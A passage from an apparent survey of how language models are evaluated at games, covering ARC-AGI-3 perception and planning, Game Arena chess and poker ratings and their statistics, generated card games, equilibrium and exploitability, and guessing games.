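The models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 played ls20 as if it were Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at bricks. Sometimes a model won a level despite misunderstanding the game. Opus 4.7 beat the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The mistake didn't matter on that level, but the next one required pushing shapes into place, and the model kept clicking on the targets.

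An agent that misunderstands the rules will make bad plans however well it searches. These replays are therefore weak evidence of how well the models would have planned if they had understood the rules. Some of the confusion may also come from the harness. GPT-5.5 kept switching between guesses that the game was like Tetris, Frogger or Pong, as a model might if it could not see its earlier reasoning.

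Banwait argues that perception, and not planning, decides the results. The models in most tests receive the grid as thousands of numbers, from which they have to reconstruct shapes and walls that a person sees at a glance. Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20 in several forms:

| What the model received | Actions used |
|---|---|
| The grid as numbers | 200 to 300, without finishing |
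| A picture | 12 to 24 |
| A picture and a description of its parts | 12 |
| The same, with the ability to run code | 6 |

The human baseline is about 10 actions. The differences are large, but each comes from a single trial on one easy level. In another trial, on a harder level of ls20, the model ran out of actions when it had only screenshots. It needed six after Banwait told it what each object was and how the game worked. This is good evidence that planning was not the obstacle on that level, but weaker evidence that perception was, because the briefing also included the rules.

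The rest of the paper doesn't settle the matter either. Banwait built an agent with a perception program that lists the objects in each frame, calculates facts such as which ones the player can reach, and guesses what each object is for. On the public games, the agent scored 59.4% in a run without this information and 63.5% in a run with it. If perception were the main obstacle, I would expect a difference of more than four points. On the contest's hidden games, earlier versions of the agent had already climbed from 0.27% to 10.98% through faster processing, better memory and a better way of sending moves. The version that added the perception program scored 16.53%, but it also changed the memory, so perception can account for at most about a third of the total improvement.

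Banwait also attributes 72% of the points the agent lost in the run without the briefing to misperception, but these are the points it lost on levels it never finished, including many it never reached. On the levels where it got stuck, it changed its guess about the goal a median of eight times, compared with once on the levels it cleared. Misreading the picture could cause this, but a player who sees the picture perfectly can also fail to guess the goal.

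The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues instead that perception is not the limiting factor, because Opus 4.6 reached 97.1% on tr87 with the grid in its usual format. But the Duke harness let the model analyse earlier frames with code, which may have helped it perceive the grid as well as remember those frames. The result shows that a model can do well with this format if it has the right tools, but not how much the format hurts performance without them.

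Preserving GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and compacting its history removed nearly all of its errors, so neither weak perception nor weak planning can have been a fixed limit on its score.

To find the cause for another model, a tester can supply what it might be missing, one thing at a time:

| Add to the test | If the score rises sharply, the model had trouble with |
|---|---|
| Its own earlier reasoning | Memory |
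| A picture or an exact list of objects and positions | Perception |
| The rules | Working out how the game behaves |
| The goal | Working out what counts as winning |

A model that still fails with all four plans badly or has trouble carrying out its plans. The execution tests in the previous section can distinguish these two problems.

### Training towards the format

A model that has never seen the test can also do well because its training included many similar games. A developer could have a model generate and solve thousands of ARC-like puzzles, then train on the solutions that a program confirms. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests that this happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier ARC tests, in which the model has to infer a rule from a few pairs of grids. Those tests represent colours as numbers. While solving one, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6,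 the correct codes, although its prompt didn't mention ARC or explain the numbers. This is strong evidence that its training data included ARC material, but it doesn't show how much the material helped.

ARC-AGI-3 is better protected against memorisation because most of its games are private and use mechanics that hardly overlap with those of the public games. A model can still learn the general style: a grid of 64 by 64 cells, a bar that shows the moves left, an easy first level and an unstated goal. People had submitted nearly a million public scorecards within weeks of the launch, so many examples were available.

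With the standard harness, the best OpenAI score rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September. Either training on similar games or a general improvement could explain the jump. Older models already had some of the ability when given suitable tools, as Opus 4.6 showed on tr87. GPT-5.6 Sol's 99% on the public games also suggests this, although Rodionov warns that the model was released after the games and limits the claim to the public set. Outsiders can't examine the training data to decide between the two explanations.

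Researchers can test whether the skill carries over. GPT-6 Astra solved only about half of the MindTopo planning tasks described earlier, in the same month that it beat the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3. The two tests differ in too many ways for this to show that its ARC-AGI-3 score depends on the format. Like obfuscation in PDDL, a closer comparison would keep the rules and levels of the private games but change the grid size, the colours, the controls and the way the screen shows lives and remaining moves. If people did as well on the altered games as on the originals but a model did much worse, the most likely explanation would be training towards the original format.

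## Playing models against each other often enough to rank them

A fixed test stops being useful once the best systems get nearly full marks, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3 within six months of its launch. A contest between systems stays useful longer because the opponents improve too. It also needs no judge, because the rules of the game determine the winner. The main difficulty is luck, so testers have to run enough games, under fair enough conditions, for the ranking to reflect skill.

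Google DeepMind runs such a contest, Game Arena, with Kaggle, Google's data-science competition site. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the chess and poker contests and gives results for leading models of February 2026. A third game, Werewolf, depends on conversation, whereas models playing chess or poker exchange no messages. They write out their reasoning before each action, but only the action affects the result.

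### Chess and Elo ratings

At each turn the model receives the position, all earlier moves in standard notation, and an instruction to play its strongest move. It does not receive a list of legal moves. If it answers with an illegal or unreadable move, the harness reports only that the move was not legal and allows up to three retries. A fourth failure loses the game. Each pair of models plays 40 games, 20 with each colour, because moving first gives White a small advantage.

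Game Arena turns the results into Elo ratings, on which the gap between two players predicts the share of points each will win. A win counts as one point and a draw as half:

A's expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A's rating − B's rating) / 400))

Gemini 3 Pro was rated 1325 and OpenAI's o3 was rated 1009, a gap of 316. Dividing the gap by 400 gives 0.79, and 10^(−0.79) is about 0.16, so Gemini's expected share of the points against o3 is 1 / 1.16, or 86%. That is about 34 points from 40 games. The ratings come from the Bradley–Terry model, which chatbot arenas also use, applied to game results instead of votes.

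If one model wins 60% of its games against another and they never draw, 40 games are usually enough to show which is stronger, because the better model will come out ahead about 87% of the time. Over four games, it would win the match only 48% of the time, lose 18% of the time, and tie the rest. Game Arena's opening event in August 2025 was a knockout with matches of at most four games, according to Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*. That format suits an exhibition but ranks models poorly. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* explains that the official ranking comes from games between every pair of models.

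Models with close ratings need many more games to rank. Gemini 3 Flash had a rating of 1297, 28 points below Gemini 3 Pro, which predicts a 54% to 46% split in Pro's favor. Distinguishing that from an even match would take about 600 games, assuming no draws. The 95% confidence intervals, 1217 to 1428 for Pro and 1205 to 1405 for Flash, overlap almost completely, so the contest did not establish which was better.

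Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also checked whether the ranking depended on one opening, since all the models favoured the Sicilian Defence. They ran a second contest that started games from 20 popular openings. Flash finished 10 points ahead of Pro, and the other nine models kept the same order.

### Poker and the luck of the deal

The poker contest uses two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, five shared cards appear in stages, and a player can bet any amount up to all their chips. Before each hand, one player must put in 1 chip (the small blind) and the other must put in 2 (the big blind). Both start every hand with 100 big blinds. The score is the number of big blinds won per 100 hands.

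A weak player with good cards can beat a strong player with bad ones, so the organisers deal every hand twice and swap the seats. Suppose one model gets two aces, its opponent gets two kings, and the first model wins 80 big blinds. In the replay, the opponent gets the aces and wins only 50. The first model is 30 ahead after each has played both hands, which is much better evidence of skill than the original 80.

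Some luck remains because the models may bet differently the second time, which changes the course of the hand. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports later results from Game Arena, with each 100-hand session scored as a win, draw or loss. Accounting for the pairing made the confidence intervals at poker about 10% narrower. Playing roughly 23% more hands would narrow them by the same amount, so paired deals help but can't replace a large sample.

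Each pair of models therefore plays 20,000 hands, which consist of 10,000 deals played twice. With ten models, each plays 180,000 hands in total. To see why such numbers matter, assume that results vary from one set of 100 hands to the next with a standard deviation of 150 big blinds. The 95% margin of error is then:

margin = 1.96 × 150 / √(number of hands / 100)

| Hands | Margin, in big blinds per 100 hands |
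|---|---|
| 3,800 (each model in PokerBattle, an earlier contest) | ±48 |
| 20,000 (one pair in Game Arena) | ±21 |
| 180,000 (each model in Game Arena) | ±7 |

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues calculated margins of about ±4 to ±12 from the actual results, so the assumed figure is reasonable. Nine of their ten models scored between −19 and +47. If each model played 3,800 hands, the margin on the difference between two models would be about 67, so a tester could not reliably tell first place from ninth.

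The middle row shows why it is risky to read too much into single pairings. A model's total over 180,000 hands can be quite precise while its result against one opponent is still uncertain by 21 big blinds.

In the later results, a full 20,000-hand poker pairing cost about $7,100, and poker took 72.5% of the money spent on ten different games. Plomecka and colleagues saved money by updating the ratings as games finished and scheduling fewer games between two models once confidence in which was better exceeded 95%. Models within 40 rating points of each other played 96% of the maximum number of games, while those at least 500 points apart played 16%.

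In a test on an earlier chess tournament, in which 18 models had played 6,120 games, the method needed an average of 1,462 of those games to produce almost the same ranking as the full tournament, with a rank correlation of 0.997. It found the right top five every time. Spreading the same number of games evenly over all pairs did so 55% of the time.

### How far skill at chess carries over to poker

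Ten models had ratings at both games in the February contests:

| Model | Chess rating | Chess place | Big blinds per 100 hands | Poker place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | 1 | −15.2 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 | 2 | +5.5 | 6 |
| o3 | 1009 | 3 | +29.7 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | 4 | +46.6 | 1 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | 5 | +27.1 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 | 6 | −19.2 | 9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | 7 | −94.9 | 10 |
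| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | 8 | +17.6 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | 9 | +12.8 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 10 | −10.1 | 7 |

The rank correlation between chess and poker is only 0.16. Gemini 3 Pro's rating predicts that it would take about 90% of the points from GPT-5.2 at chess, yet at poker it finished behind GPT-5.2 by 62 big blinds per 100 hands. Both gaps are far larger than the margins of error, so the low correlation is not the result of playing too few games to rank the models reliably.

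With only ten models, a measured correlation of 0.16 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7. Plomecka and colleagues' later ratings include 28 models with results at both games, with a rank correlation of 0.34 between chess and poker. Much of the disagreement comes from Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came fourth and fifth at chess but last and second to last at poker. Without them, the correlation rises to 0.58.

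Chess and poker skill are probably related, but a chess rating doesn't reliably predict how well a particular model will play poker. Some models do well at both. GPT-6 Astra, for example, came second of the 28 models at chess and first at poker. The newest models, including Gemini 4 Carbon, which leads at chess, did not yet have poker ratings.

In February, Gemini 3 Pro struggled at poker at least partly because it folded too much. When it had the big blind and its opponent raised, it folded 44% of the time, compared with 8% for GPT-5.2. Against only one opponent, many mediocre hands are worth playing, and a player who keeps folding gives away the blinds. This looks like a specific bad habit, and it doesn't necessarily mean the model is poor at reasoning about hidden cards in general.

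The ranking of two models can change from one game to another, even among games without hidden information. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly equal overall ratings in the first of the later releases. Opus won 54 games to 13, with one draw, across checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes and Lines of Action, but lost all eight chess games. It also lost at poker, by 118 sessions to 82. A tester who used only chess or only checkers would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model was better at board games.

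### Ratings without an outside reference

A contest like this compares its players only with one another. Game Arena sets the lowest-rated model to zero, so Gemini 3 Pro's rating of 1325 puts it 1,325 points above DeepSeek V3.2, and a human player rated 1325 could be much stronger or weaker. If every model improved equally, the ratings would not change.

Testers can get an absolute measure by adding opponents of known strength. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues matched models against the chess engine Stockfish at several skill settings, but they consider the estimates less reliable for models outside the range of those settings. ChessBenchLLM, a public ranking, uses engines with established ratings on the chess website Lichess, including Maia engines, which imitate human players of a particular level.

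In November 2026, ChessBenchLLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* rated Gemini 4 Carbon at 2243. That corresponds to roughly 2130 on the International Chess Federation's scale, the level of a strong club player and far below the best engines. But the Lichess estimate is based on only 13 games, and its 95% interval is 2038 to 2449.

The two chess rankings also disagree about some models. In the later Game Arena results, GPT-5.5 is 111 points above GPT-5.6 Sol. On ChessBenchLLM, at the settings that let models reason before they move, GPT-5.5 is rated between 378 and 523 and GPT-5.6 Sol between 1225 and 1587. A program that plays random legal moves is rated 400 there. ChessBenchLLM allows only one retry after an illegal move and asks for moves in a different notation, either of which might hurt one model more than another. Settings and harness matter here, as they did on ARC-AGI-3.

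Testers can also avoid opponents. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* consists of 100 new positions, each with a single best move according to Stockfish, so the score does not depend on which other models take part. However, it tests single moves, and a whole game also requires a player to stay consistent over dozens of them.

In poker, a model can be compared with a player who folds every hand, without running extra games. That player loses half a big blind per hand in one seat and at most one in the other, so at most 75 big blinds per 100 hands. GPT-5 mini lost 95, so it would have done better by folding every hand. This can't be seen from its last-place ranking alone.

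*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides a reference point for the top of a ranking. It tested eight older language models against DeepCFR, a program that approximates equilibrium play, in a version of Texas Hold'em with limited bets, and all eight lost. Each pairing had only 100 games, which is too few to rank the models, but it is unlikely that all eight lost by luck. The newest of these models date from 2025, so the result does not settle how current ones would do.

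Poker scores also depend heavily on who else is playing. Winnings and losses in the February contest add up to zero, and GPT-5 mini accounts for 68% of the net losses. Grok 4 came third although it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It won 90% of its sessions against GPT-5 mini, so it might well have placed lower without such a weak player in the field. GPT-5.2's first place is more secure because it beat every opponent.

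### Losses that do not come from bad strategy

A model may lose at chess because it chooses poor moves or because it loses track of where the pieces are. In the February contest, the Gemini models needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game on average, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 needed more than five and often more than ten. In games with many retries, only 10% to 20% of the retries came in the first half. Leaving the king in check was a common error.

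Illegal moves can badly distort a ranking. On ChessBenchLLM, where a second illegal attempt on the same turn loses the game, a program that moves at random has won 1,458 of its 2,003 games. Random moves rarely produce checkmate, so most of these wins probably came from opponents that broke the rules.

Illegal moves only partly explain the low ratings in Game Arena. Stockfish's estimates of who was winning show the weaker models falling steadily behind through the middle of the game, so their legal moves were poor too. But a model can also choose a poor legal move because it is wrong about where the pieces are. To separate these causes, a tester could repeat the contest with a clear diagram and a list of legal moves at each turn, and report forfeits separately for both versions. A model that rises sharply in the ranking was having trouble with the position or the rules.

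Technical limits may cause losses too. In the later results, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest rating at chess, checkers, Four in a Row and Lines of Action but came last of 39 models at Dots and Boxes. It used about 46,000 tokens per turn at that game, more than twice as many as any other model. It might be bad at the game, but a tester should first check whether it hit a time or token limit.

### What the poker players were told

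The poker instructions, which professional players helped to write, tell a model to maximise its expected winnings. Stating the aim makes the results easier to interpret, because a model might otherwise protect its chips or try to be entertaining. But the instructions also recommend that the model play an equilibrium strategy by default and depart from it to exploit an opponent's weaknesses, and they ask it to reason with concepts such as pot odds, which compare the cost of a call with the size of the pot. A good score therefore shows that a model can carry out a recommended approach, but not whether it would have found that approach itself. A second contest that stated only the aim would answer that question.

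The harness also makes it unusually easy to learn about an opponent. It reveals both players' private cards after every hand, even when someone folded, whereas folded cards stay hidden in ordinary poker. It gives each model a record of all the earlier hands in the session. The contest therefore rewards adapting as well as playing soundly from the start. A tester could estimate how much adaptation matters by comparing the first and last 20 hands of many sessions between the same two models. If one model learns faster, its winnings should grow as the session goes on.

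## Generating new games and comparing play with the exact optimum

Language models are trained on a lot of text about chess and poker, so a good result at either may partly reflect recall. Testers can reduce this problem by generating games that no model has seen. A contest between models shows only which one is better, and the winner may still play badly. If the games are small enough to solve exactly, testers can instead compare each model's play with the optimum.

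### Exploitability and solved games

Solving a two-player zero-sum game means computing an equilibrium. This also gives the game's value, which is the average result when both sides play perfectly. A strategy's exploitability is how much more than the game's value a perfect opponent who knows the strategy could win against it per round.

The value of rock-paper-scissors is zero. Against the earlier example of a player who picks rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the three possible replies give these results, weighted by how often each choice occurs:

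| Reply | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Paper | +0.50 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Scissors | −0.50 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

The best reply is always paper, so the strategy's exploitability is 0.25. A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1.

Kuhn poker, which Harold Kuhn published in 1950, is a small solved game with hidden cards. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and gets one card, and either may then bet one more chip, which the other must match or fold. In one equilibrium, the first player always starts by checking (not betting). If the second player then bets, the first player folds a jack, calls with a queen a third of the time and always calls with a king. The second player always bets a king, never bets a queen, and bluffs with a jack a third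 of the time. The first player's average results are:

| First player's card | Second player's card | Chips won |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | −1 |
| Jack | King | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | +2/3 |
| Queen | King | −4/3 |
| King | Jack | +4/3 |
| King | Queen | +1 |

These add up to −1/3. The six deals are equally likely, so the value of the game to the first player is −1/18, or a loss of about 0.056 chips per hand. A tester who didn't know this might mistake a small, steady loss for weak play.

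### Distance from equilibrium in random payoff tables

Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, generated random payoff tables like the one for rock-paper-scissors and asked a model for both players' strategies. Their score adds what each player could gain by switching to the best reply, and divides by twice the range of payoffs:

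distance = (first player's possible gain + second player's possible gain) / (2 × (highest payoff − lowest payoff))

If both players in rock-paper-scissors pick rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, each could gain 0.25 by switching to paper. The gains total 0.5 and the payoffs run from −1 to 1, so the distance is 0.5 / 4, or 0.125. The study counts anything below 0.10 as a success, which is fairly lenient. If one player instead chose all three moves equally often, the distance would fall to 0.0625 and the pair would pass, although the other player's strategy would be as exploitable as before.

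The model, Qwen3.5-9B, succeeded on 34% of tables with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five, even though the researchers counted the best of four attempts. The simple rule of always choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome succeeded on 72%, 74% and 28%.

The same model got every textbook game right, and Nie and colleagues conclude that it recalled their solutions. That is plausible, but the random tables may also be harder, because they have different payoffs as well as no familiar names. Testing the model on the same payoffs with and without the names would separate the two explanations, as obfuscation does for PDDL.

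The model improved after training on solved tables with two or three actions. It then succeeded on 61% of tables with five, or 33% counting only its first attempt. The researchers also hid three-action games inside twelve-action tables by adding actions that no sensible player would choose. The trained model solved 95% of these but only about 1% of ordinary twelve-action tables. It could therefore read a large table and write a long answer, but it couldn't handle a game in which many actions mattered. Qwen3.5-9B is a small model, so these figures are weak evidence of how the strongest models would do.

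### A generator of card games

In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) built a program that generates two-player betting games with hidden cards. The program uses a number called a seed to set the deck, the hand sizes, the order of betting and extra phases such as auctions or peeks at the opponent's cards. It also generates the rulebook. The same seed and settings always produce the same game, so other testers can repeat the experiment.

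Many random combinations of rules make poor games. The program plays each one 2,000 times with random moves and rejects it if:

- players make more than ten moves each on average;
- one seat wins more than 65% of the deals that have a winner;
- more than 40% of the conditions in the rules almost always or almost never hold;
- more than 20% of the phases occur in fewer than 5% of deals;
- some branch of the rules can never apply.

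2,000 of 12,351 seeds passed, about one in six. The researchers then picked 50 games that differed as much as possible from one another.

Seed 4643 is an example of the games the models faced. The deck has eight cards, the 10, jack, queen and king of two suits. Each player starts with ten chips, puts in three and gets three cards. Between two rounds of betting, each may peek at one of the opponent's cards, at a 50% risk of paying a chip, and then both draw another card. Later phases depend on the cards. If either player holds a pair, for example, both secretly choose "Press", "Hold" or "Bluff". The higher total wins, but a pair of jacks earns three extra points and each king loses three. Habits from ordinary poker would mislead a player here, because a king is worth only 10, less than a jack, and a pair of jacks beats a pair of queens by 25 to 24.

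The researchers measured five kinds of complexity by having simple programs play the games:

| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| State space | How many different situations the players can meet |
| Temporal contingency | How much the comparison between actions changes with later play and unseen cards |
| Opponent dependence | How much that comparison changes with the opponent |
| Information | How much a player gains by taking its own cards into account |
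| Precision | How much a near miss costs compared with the best action |

A high temporal contingency score does not mean that a game requires planning ahead. Shadarevian and colleagues point out that a game with a single move and a hidden coin toss can get the highest possible score.

Generated rules can also contain unnoticed mistakes. To look for them, the researchers had a model rebuild each game from its rulebook and compared the result with the original program. When they planted harmful rule changes, this method caught 66 of 68. Their checks found one programming error, which affected about 1% of matches, and showed that 34 of the 50 rulebooks had missing or wrong details. After corrections and reruns, no model moved by more than one place in the ranking.

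### Larger gaps on harder games

Twelve models played 40,412 matches. Nine of the models played in April and May 2026, and the other three played in September. Each match was one deal, and each pair of models played every deal twice, swapping seats. At each turn, the model received the information the rules allowed it to have and a list of legal actions. The list nearly eliminated the illegal moves that distort chess rankings, and no model gave unusable answers on more than 0.33% of its moves.

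The difference between two models' ratings predicts the margin between them in chips per game. Winning three chips from an opponent counts as a margin of six.

| Model | All 50 games | Eight hardest games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.72 | +1.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | +1.22 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.63 | +0.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | +1.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | +0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.45 | +1.10 |
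| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.16 | +0.11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 | −0.26 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | −0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.47 | −1.07 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −1.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −4.05 |

The gap between first and last grows by a factor of 1.7, from 3.3 chips to 5.6. Llama is far behind the rest but doesn't cause the widening, since the gap more than doubles without it, from 1.27 chips to 2.74. The order of the top six is uncertain, particularly for the September models (GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1), which met only three to five opponents each.

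The figure of 1.7 partly reflects how the researchers chose the hardest games. They weighted the five measures by how strongly each separated the models, so the score favours games with large gaps. When they instead chose the eight games with the highest temporal contingency, without using any model's results, the gap was still 5.2 chips. Higher stakes affect the figure more than the selection method does. After the researchers adjusted for how much payoffs vary under random play, the gap on the hardest games was 1.35 times the overall gap.

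A tester with less money could use fewer games but might get a less accurate ranking. Random sets of 12 games typically gave a ranking that correlated at 0.94 with the full one, but in the worst 5% of sets the correlation was 0.78 or less. Ranking the models by matches won instead of chips also gave a noticeably different order, with a correlation of 0.77. Chips are the fairer measure because the models were instructed to maximise them.

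### Play against the equilibrium

The researchers solved 27 of the 50 games and had ten models play against the equilibrium strategy. The five strongest broke even, with an average loss of 0.004 chips per deal and a 95% interval from a loss of 0.24 to a gain of 0.28. The three weakest lost 0.88.

A strategy that breaks even with an equilibrium player can still lose to other opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even on average against an equilibrium opponent, who never changes its play to exploit this, but loses to anyone who responds with paper.

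Shadarevian and colleagues therefore tested directly for predictable play. In situations where the equilibrium strategy mixes several actions, they gave each model the same prompt ten times. GPT-6 Astra was highly predictable, changing its answer in only 9% of these situations. But an opponent who knew these habits could have won only about 0.02 chips per deal from Astra, 0.06 from the top models on average and 0.13 from the weakest. These figures are calculated as if the model played all its other moves at equilibrium, so they don't measure its full exploitability.

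The researchers also scored 66,306 tournament decisions by regret, the number of chips an action gives up compared with the best one. GPT-6 Astra had zero regret on 99.1% of its decisions. The strongest group of models had zero regret on 98% of decisions in the easiest third of the games and 93% in the hardest third, while the weakest group fell from 89% to 69%. Few of the hardest games were small enough to solve, so the evidence for those games comes mostly from models playing one another.

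### More thinking and a known opponent

Four models played the same deals with low and high reasoning effort. Each won between 0.06 and 0.53 more chips per game at high effort. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain was statistically significant, and it came from three games. This is weak evidence that longer reasoning improves play in these games.

Seeing the opponent's strategy had a clearer effect, improving results by an average of 0.72 chips per game. The researchers had three models write complete strategies as programs for 20 games. Five models, including those three, then played against the programs with the opponent's strategy in their prompt, and three of the five also played without it.

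On five solved games, the researchers could score play from 0, for the worst possible response to the program, to 1, for the best. Lucky deals can raise a score slightly above 1.

| Model | Strategy shown | Strategy hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The two stronger models could work out an almost perfect response once they knew the opponent's strategy. In the hidden games they lacked that knowledge, and a single deal gave them little chance to acquire it. Llama played no better when it was shown the strategy, so it had trouble working out a response. A tester can use this comparison in any game to find out whether a system lacks knowledge of its opponent or has trouble working out a response.

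### Predicting play in other games

Before running any matches on ten new games from the generator, the researchers predicted how well each model would do. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the results. On ten card games without betting, the results had a correlation of 0.83 with the original ranking. The researchers also built six quite different games, including a board game, a market and a negotiation. The original ranking correlated at 0.95 with the models' combined results on all six, and at between 0.66 and 0.88 with the results on each game.

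General ability might explain this, since one factor accounts for most differences between models across benchmarks. The researchers compared their ranking with LMArena, where the public votes on chatbots' answers. LMArena scores had a correlation of only 0.72 with results on the six games. Among models with equal LMArena scores, the correlation between the original ranking and the new results was still 0.90, with a 95% interval from 0.34 to 1.00. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest LMArena score of these models but tied for fifth place at the betting games.

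This is good evidence that the ranking measures something that votes on conversation do not. It is weaker evidence of a strategic ability separate from general ability, because votes measure general ability imperfectly. An average of many benchmarks would be a stronger control. All the games ran on the same software and came with long written rulebooks, and a shared format can make scores agree across games. The size of the effect is also uncertain because there were only ten models.

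### Whether equilibrium is the right standard

One of the generated games shows how equilibrium play can lose chips. It has three cards, a jack, a queen and a king, and the rules reveal who holds the queen. At equilibrium, a player with the jack bluffs 9 times out of 13. GPT-6 Astra worked this out and bluffed against Llama 3.3 70B, but Llama always calls with the queen, so Astra lost six chips each time. Astra's rating on this game was −0.95, although it ranked first overall. The rating comes from few matches and could be partly luck, but bluffing a player who never folds is clearly a mistake.

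In that game the equilibrium strategy at least limits a player's losses, but with more than two players it may not. In a well-known guessing game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The average can't exceed 100, so the target can't exceed about 67. If everyone sees this and stays at or below that number, the target can't exceed about 44, and so on down to 0. The equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0, but a player who chooses 0 among people who don't reason that far will usually lose.

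Dolan (2026), in *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI*, reports that language models often outperform people at games of this kind. The paper behind the report, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, compares the models' guesses with those of people in earlier experiments, and does not count wins. In one of those experiments, students guessed 36.73 on average, which puts the target at about 24.5:

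| Player | Average guess | Distance from 24.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 22.24 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 22.01 | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.22 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.86 | 9.6 |
| Students | 36.73 | 12.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.80 | 21.7 |

Llama guessed closest to the equilibrium but furthest from the target, and an average student would beat its average guess. The other four models did better than the average student, but only the closest of 18 players wins, so this doesn't show that they would win often. The prompt told each model that it had the same skills and intelligence as its opponents, so the models may have been imitating students instead of trying to beat them.

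With only two players, equilibrium is the right standard. The lower number always wins, because the target is below the midpoint of the two guesses. If the guesses are 30 and 10, the target is 13.3 and 10 wins. So choosing 0 is never worse than any other choice, whoever the opponent is. All five models failed to find this strategy, and their guesses against first-year students averaged between 18.7 and 26.0.

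*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in the larger game against recorded human players. GPT-4.1, an older model that does not reason before answering, won 17% of its sessions, while GPT-5.6 Sol won 10% and GPT-5.4 won 8%. The researchers separately asked the models for a first guess. Five of the 14 general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, gave guesses about 34 to 36 points away from people's, as they would if they nearly always chose 0. Those five won 8% to 11% of their sessions, while eight of the other nine won 12% to 17%. This suggests that reasoning all the way to the equilibrium lowers a model's chance of winning. Testers should report such win rates alongside the rate expected from luck, which is about 6% in a group of 18.

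Jia and colleagues (2025) propose using behavioural game theory instead of scoring models by their closeness to equilibrium. This field studies how players actually reason, often by estimating how many steps ahead they think. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) explains these levels. A level-0 player chooses naively, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, and a level-2 player responds to level-1 players. In the guessing game, where players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, level 1 chooses 33 and level 2 chooses 22 if naive guesses average 50.

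A system's level describes its reasoning better than the distance of its guess from 0 does, but a higher level isn't always better play. If everyone else is at level 1, a level-2 player will beat a level-5 player. A model also doesn't necessarily have one fixed level. Llama 4 Maverick guessed 0.46 on average when Alekseenko and colleagues described its opponents as people who score high on a test of careful reasoning, and 23.10 when they described them as low scorers. A tester who saw only one of these results would misjudge how deeply the model can reason.

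Estimates also vary between studies. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* puts its model players between levels 0 and 1, below people, whereas most of the models' guesses in the Alekseenko study imply deeper reasoning than people's. Model size may explain some of the disagreement. In the same game with students, the smallest Llama model in that study guessed 53 on average and the largest 17.66.

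The right standard depends on whom the system will face. Exploitability matters most against determined adversaries in two-player zero-sum games. If the system will face ordinary people, its winnings against a sample of them are more informative. That sample has to match the conditions of use, because people also adjust to their opponents. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) finds that people guess lower numbers when they play against language models than against other people, so a guess that wins in one group may lose in the other.

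## Separating talk from strategy in games that need both

Most of the games in the previous two sections did not let players talk. In other games, players negotiate, make promises and accuse one another, so a win may come from good strategy, persuasive language or both. To find out how much each contributed, testers can forbid messages, change the messages without changing how moves are chosen, compare what players say with what they do, or score each role separately.

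### Diplomacy and Cicero

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each controlling a European power before the First World War, compete for 34 supply centres. The first to hold 18 wins. Each turn begins with private negotiations between pairs of players, after which everyone reveals their orders at the same time. A unit can move, hold its position or support another unit, including another player's. Players start with only three or four units each, so they rarely make much progress without another player's support, but the rules don't require anyone to keep a promise.

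If nobody reaches 18 centres, a common scoring rule squares each player's number of centres and divides by the sum of all the squares. A player with 16 centres whose surviving opponents have 10 and 8 scores 16² / (16² + 10² + 8²), or 61%. The seven players' scores add up to 100%, so the average is 14.3%.

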